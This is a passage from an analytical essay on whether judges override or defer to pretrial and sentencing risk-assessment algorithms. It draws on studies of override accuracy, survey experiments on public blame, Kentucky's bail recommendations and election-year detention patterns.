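Overriding may still be the right thing to do if judges notice what the tool misses. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this in a large mid-Atlantic city. They took the share of defendants each judge released and asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the same share, starting with the lowest scores:

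*effect of the judge's discretion* = *judge's misconduct rate* − *algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate*

Because the method holds the release rate fixed, it does not count a judge as less skilled just for being more lenient. The second rate is hard to estimate, since nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants, and the researchers could estimate the missing outcomes by comparing the two groups of judges.

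Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or 15 percent. When they overrode the algorithm, 90 percent of judges did worse than it would have, and nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had chosen at random. The 10 percent who beat the algorithm were much less likely than the others to have worked in law enforcement, but had similar politics and years of experience.

The better judges seem to have made good use of facts the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and a defendant's finances when deciding on money bail, while the less skilled judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also put too much weight on out-of-state addresses, which predict little. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi caution that the study covers only 62 judges.

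The 90 percent figure does not necessarily hold for judges in general. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that an analysis of the randomized trial found that the Public Safety Assessment alone made more errors than judges alone, and recommended cash bail when it was not needed. The quality of an override depends on how good the tool is as well as on the judge.

Angelova and colleagues found that after hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the less skilled judges became much more likely to detain other people who were clearly low risk. Albright notes that this could reflect fear of public scrutiny. But the skilled judges, who work in the same city and read the same headlines, reacted less. The reaction was also concentrated on defendants who resembled a typical violent suspect. This pattern looks more like a mistake about risk than an attempt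 to protect a reputation, although a judge could be doing both.

### The reasons judges give

Interviews and observation could reveal motives that court records don't. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), by the philosopher Dasha Pruss, examines judges' resistance to a sentencing tool in Pennsylvania. A summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute emphasizes organizational influences on that resistance. It says that judges follow such tools inconsistently and treat different types of defendants differently, although researchers have tended to assume, without evidence, that judges rely on the tools uncritically.

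This makes it less natural to assume by default that judges use algorithms to deflect blame, since a judge would have to use a tool, or at least mention it, to do so. If judges ignore a score because their workplace gives them no reason to consult it, fear of the public's reaction may have little influence either way.

The remarks from New York suggest that judges use official rules more selectively. A judge who says in open court that the law requires a release is addressing the prosecutor, the victim's family and any reporters present. When the decision is popular, the judge has no need to mention the law. Someone who counted only the times judges cite an official rule would conclude that they defer to it, even if they had already made up their minds.

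Advice from other officials may also protect judges from blame. In the mid-Atlantic city, pretrial officers recommended overriding the algorithm in about 8 percent of cases, almost always toward detention. A judge who detained one of those defendants went against the algorithm but had an official's support.

### Expected blame and measured blame

Judges who follow algorithmic advice to protect themselves from blame share Surden's expectation, but the survey experiments by Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy did not support it. The table compares that expectation with the measurements and with what judges did.

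| Situation | What a judge seeking cover would expect | What survey respondents reported | What judges did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows advice to be lenient, and the defendant does harm | Less blame than for deciding alone | No less blame, and perhaps slightly more | In Kentucky, granted lenient bail far more often once the state advised it |
| Overrides advice to be strict, and the defendant does harm | More blame than for deciding alone | Perhaps slightly more, mainly from people who trust experts | In Angelova and colleagues' hearings, two-thirds of those defendants went free |

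The real conflict is in the first row. In Albright's model, a judge who expected the survey result would assign a mistake the usual penalty of 5, or a little more, and would grant lenient bail no more often than before. But Kentucky's judges granted it much more often.

The simplest way to reconcile the two is to suppose that judges misread public opinion. This is plausible because they get little feedback. Few releases end in a crime that makes the news, and a judge who followed the advice in one of those cases cannot see how much criticism there would have been without the advice. Judges also hear from people angry enough to write or call, whose views may differ from those of a survey sample. But this explanation has no direct support. Researchers could test it by giving judges the survey stories and asking them to guess the public's average answer.

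Judges may instead have correctly predicted how a different audience would react. The best evidence comes from elections. Angelova and colleagues found that judges up for reelection were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before a competitive partisan election. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterward, and misconduct rates hardly changed. Nothing about the defendants explains that timing. The judges seem to have worried about what an election opponent could say, even though Ozer and colleagues' respondents said the advice would not affect their vote.

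Even if all of Ozer and colleagues' respondents told the truth, judges could still be right to worry, because a few votes can decide a close race. This applies to some judges more than others. The Center for Effective Government at the University of Chicago reports that 87 percent of the roughly 10,000 state trial and appellate judges face voters at some point in office. UCLA Anderson Review's *Narrowing a Theory on Why Judges Get Tough before Elections* describes a study by Christian Dippel and Michael Poyker that found harsher sentences before elections only where the contest was competitive. If judges mainly fear losing elections, those with safe seats should care less about protection from blame.

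The election finding is also ambiguous, because a judge who wants to look tough will detain more high-risk defendants whether or not an algorithm recommends it. To attribute the finding to the advice, researchers would need to compare judges who faced the same election with and without a recommendation.

Decision-makers may also fear blame from their supervisors. Albright cites David Hausman's study of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, where release rates fell by half after the agency removed recommendations to release. Its officers do not run for office, so fear of voters cannot explain the drop. Fear of a superior could, but so could ordinary obedience. The agency changed its risk predictions at the same time, so removing the recommendations may not be the only cause.

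A survey story may also miss how a scandal unfolds. Respondents read about one death once and then rate the judge. Real coverage may run for weeks, with new details about the victim and a demand that the judge explain the release. Advice may be most useful at that point, because it gives the judge an answer, but survey respondents never see the judge attacked or using the advice as an excuse. Advice could also do more damage in a long scandal, as it did for the Milwaukee prosecutor. An experiment could show people several news reports over a few days and let the judge reply in one of them.

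The source of the advice also differs. Ozer and colleagues' algorithm came from computer scientists and criminal justice experts. Kentucky's recommendation came from the legislature, and Albright argues that the legislature gave judges cover. People may forgive a judge for following state policy but not for trusting software. If so, the two results do not conflict, because the surveys tested a weaker excuse than the one Kentucky's judges had. This seems at least as likely as judges widely misjudging public opinion, and researchers could test it by changing only who recommends probation in the survey story.

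### If the protection is not there

If some judges follow advice to avoid blame and the public blames them anyway, they are held responsible for a choice that someone else largely shaped. Kentucky's legislature made lenient bail the recommendation for every score below 14, which covered about 90 percent of cases. According to Albright, a cut-off of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. By choosing 14, lawmakers changed thousands of decisions, but voters angry about one of them are likely to blame the judge. A state could at least publish who set the cut-off and what error rate they thought acceptable.

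Deferring to an algorithm out of fear of blame isn't always bad for defendants or the public. Where nine in ten judges do worse than the algorithm when they override it, a fearful judge who follows it may make better predictions than a confident one who doesn't. The harm comes when fear also leads the skilled minority, whose overrides reduce misconduct, to defer. A rule that made every override risky would discourage their overrides too.

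If lenient recommendations work because judges believe that following them protects against blame, telling judges that surveys find no such protection could also undo some of the increase in lenient bail that Kentucky's reformers wanted. The same information would weaken harsh recommendations too. Keeping judges misinformed is hard to defend, so a legislature that wants its advice followed would do better to provide real protection, for example by having its members publicly defend judges who relied on the advice.

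Courts could also ask judges for reasons both when they follow the advice and when they depart from it. Kentucky required an explanation only for departures, so a judge with doubts could avoid explaining by following the advice. If judges had to name a fact about the defendant in either case, the record would give an appeal court or a reporter something to examine besides the recommendation. Such reasons can be perfunctory, as "flight risk" probably often is.

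In Angelova and colleagues' data, judges were more likely to follow advice to detain just before elections, when public scrutiny was greatest, than a few months later. Defendants with high scores were therefore more likely to await trial in jail if their hearings fell just before the vote, but there was no clear reduction in misconduct.
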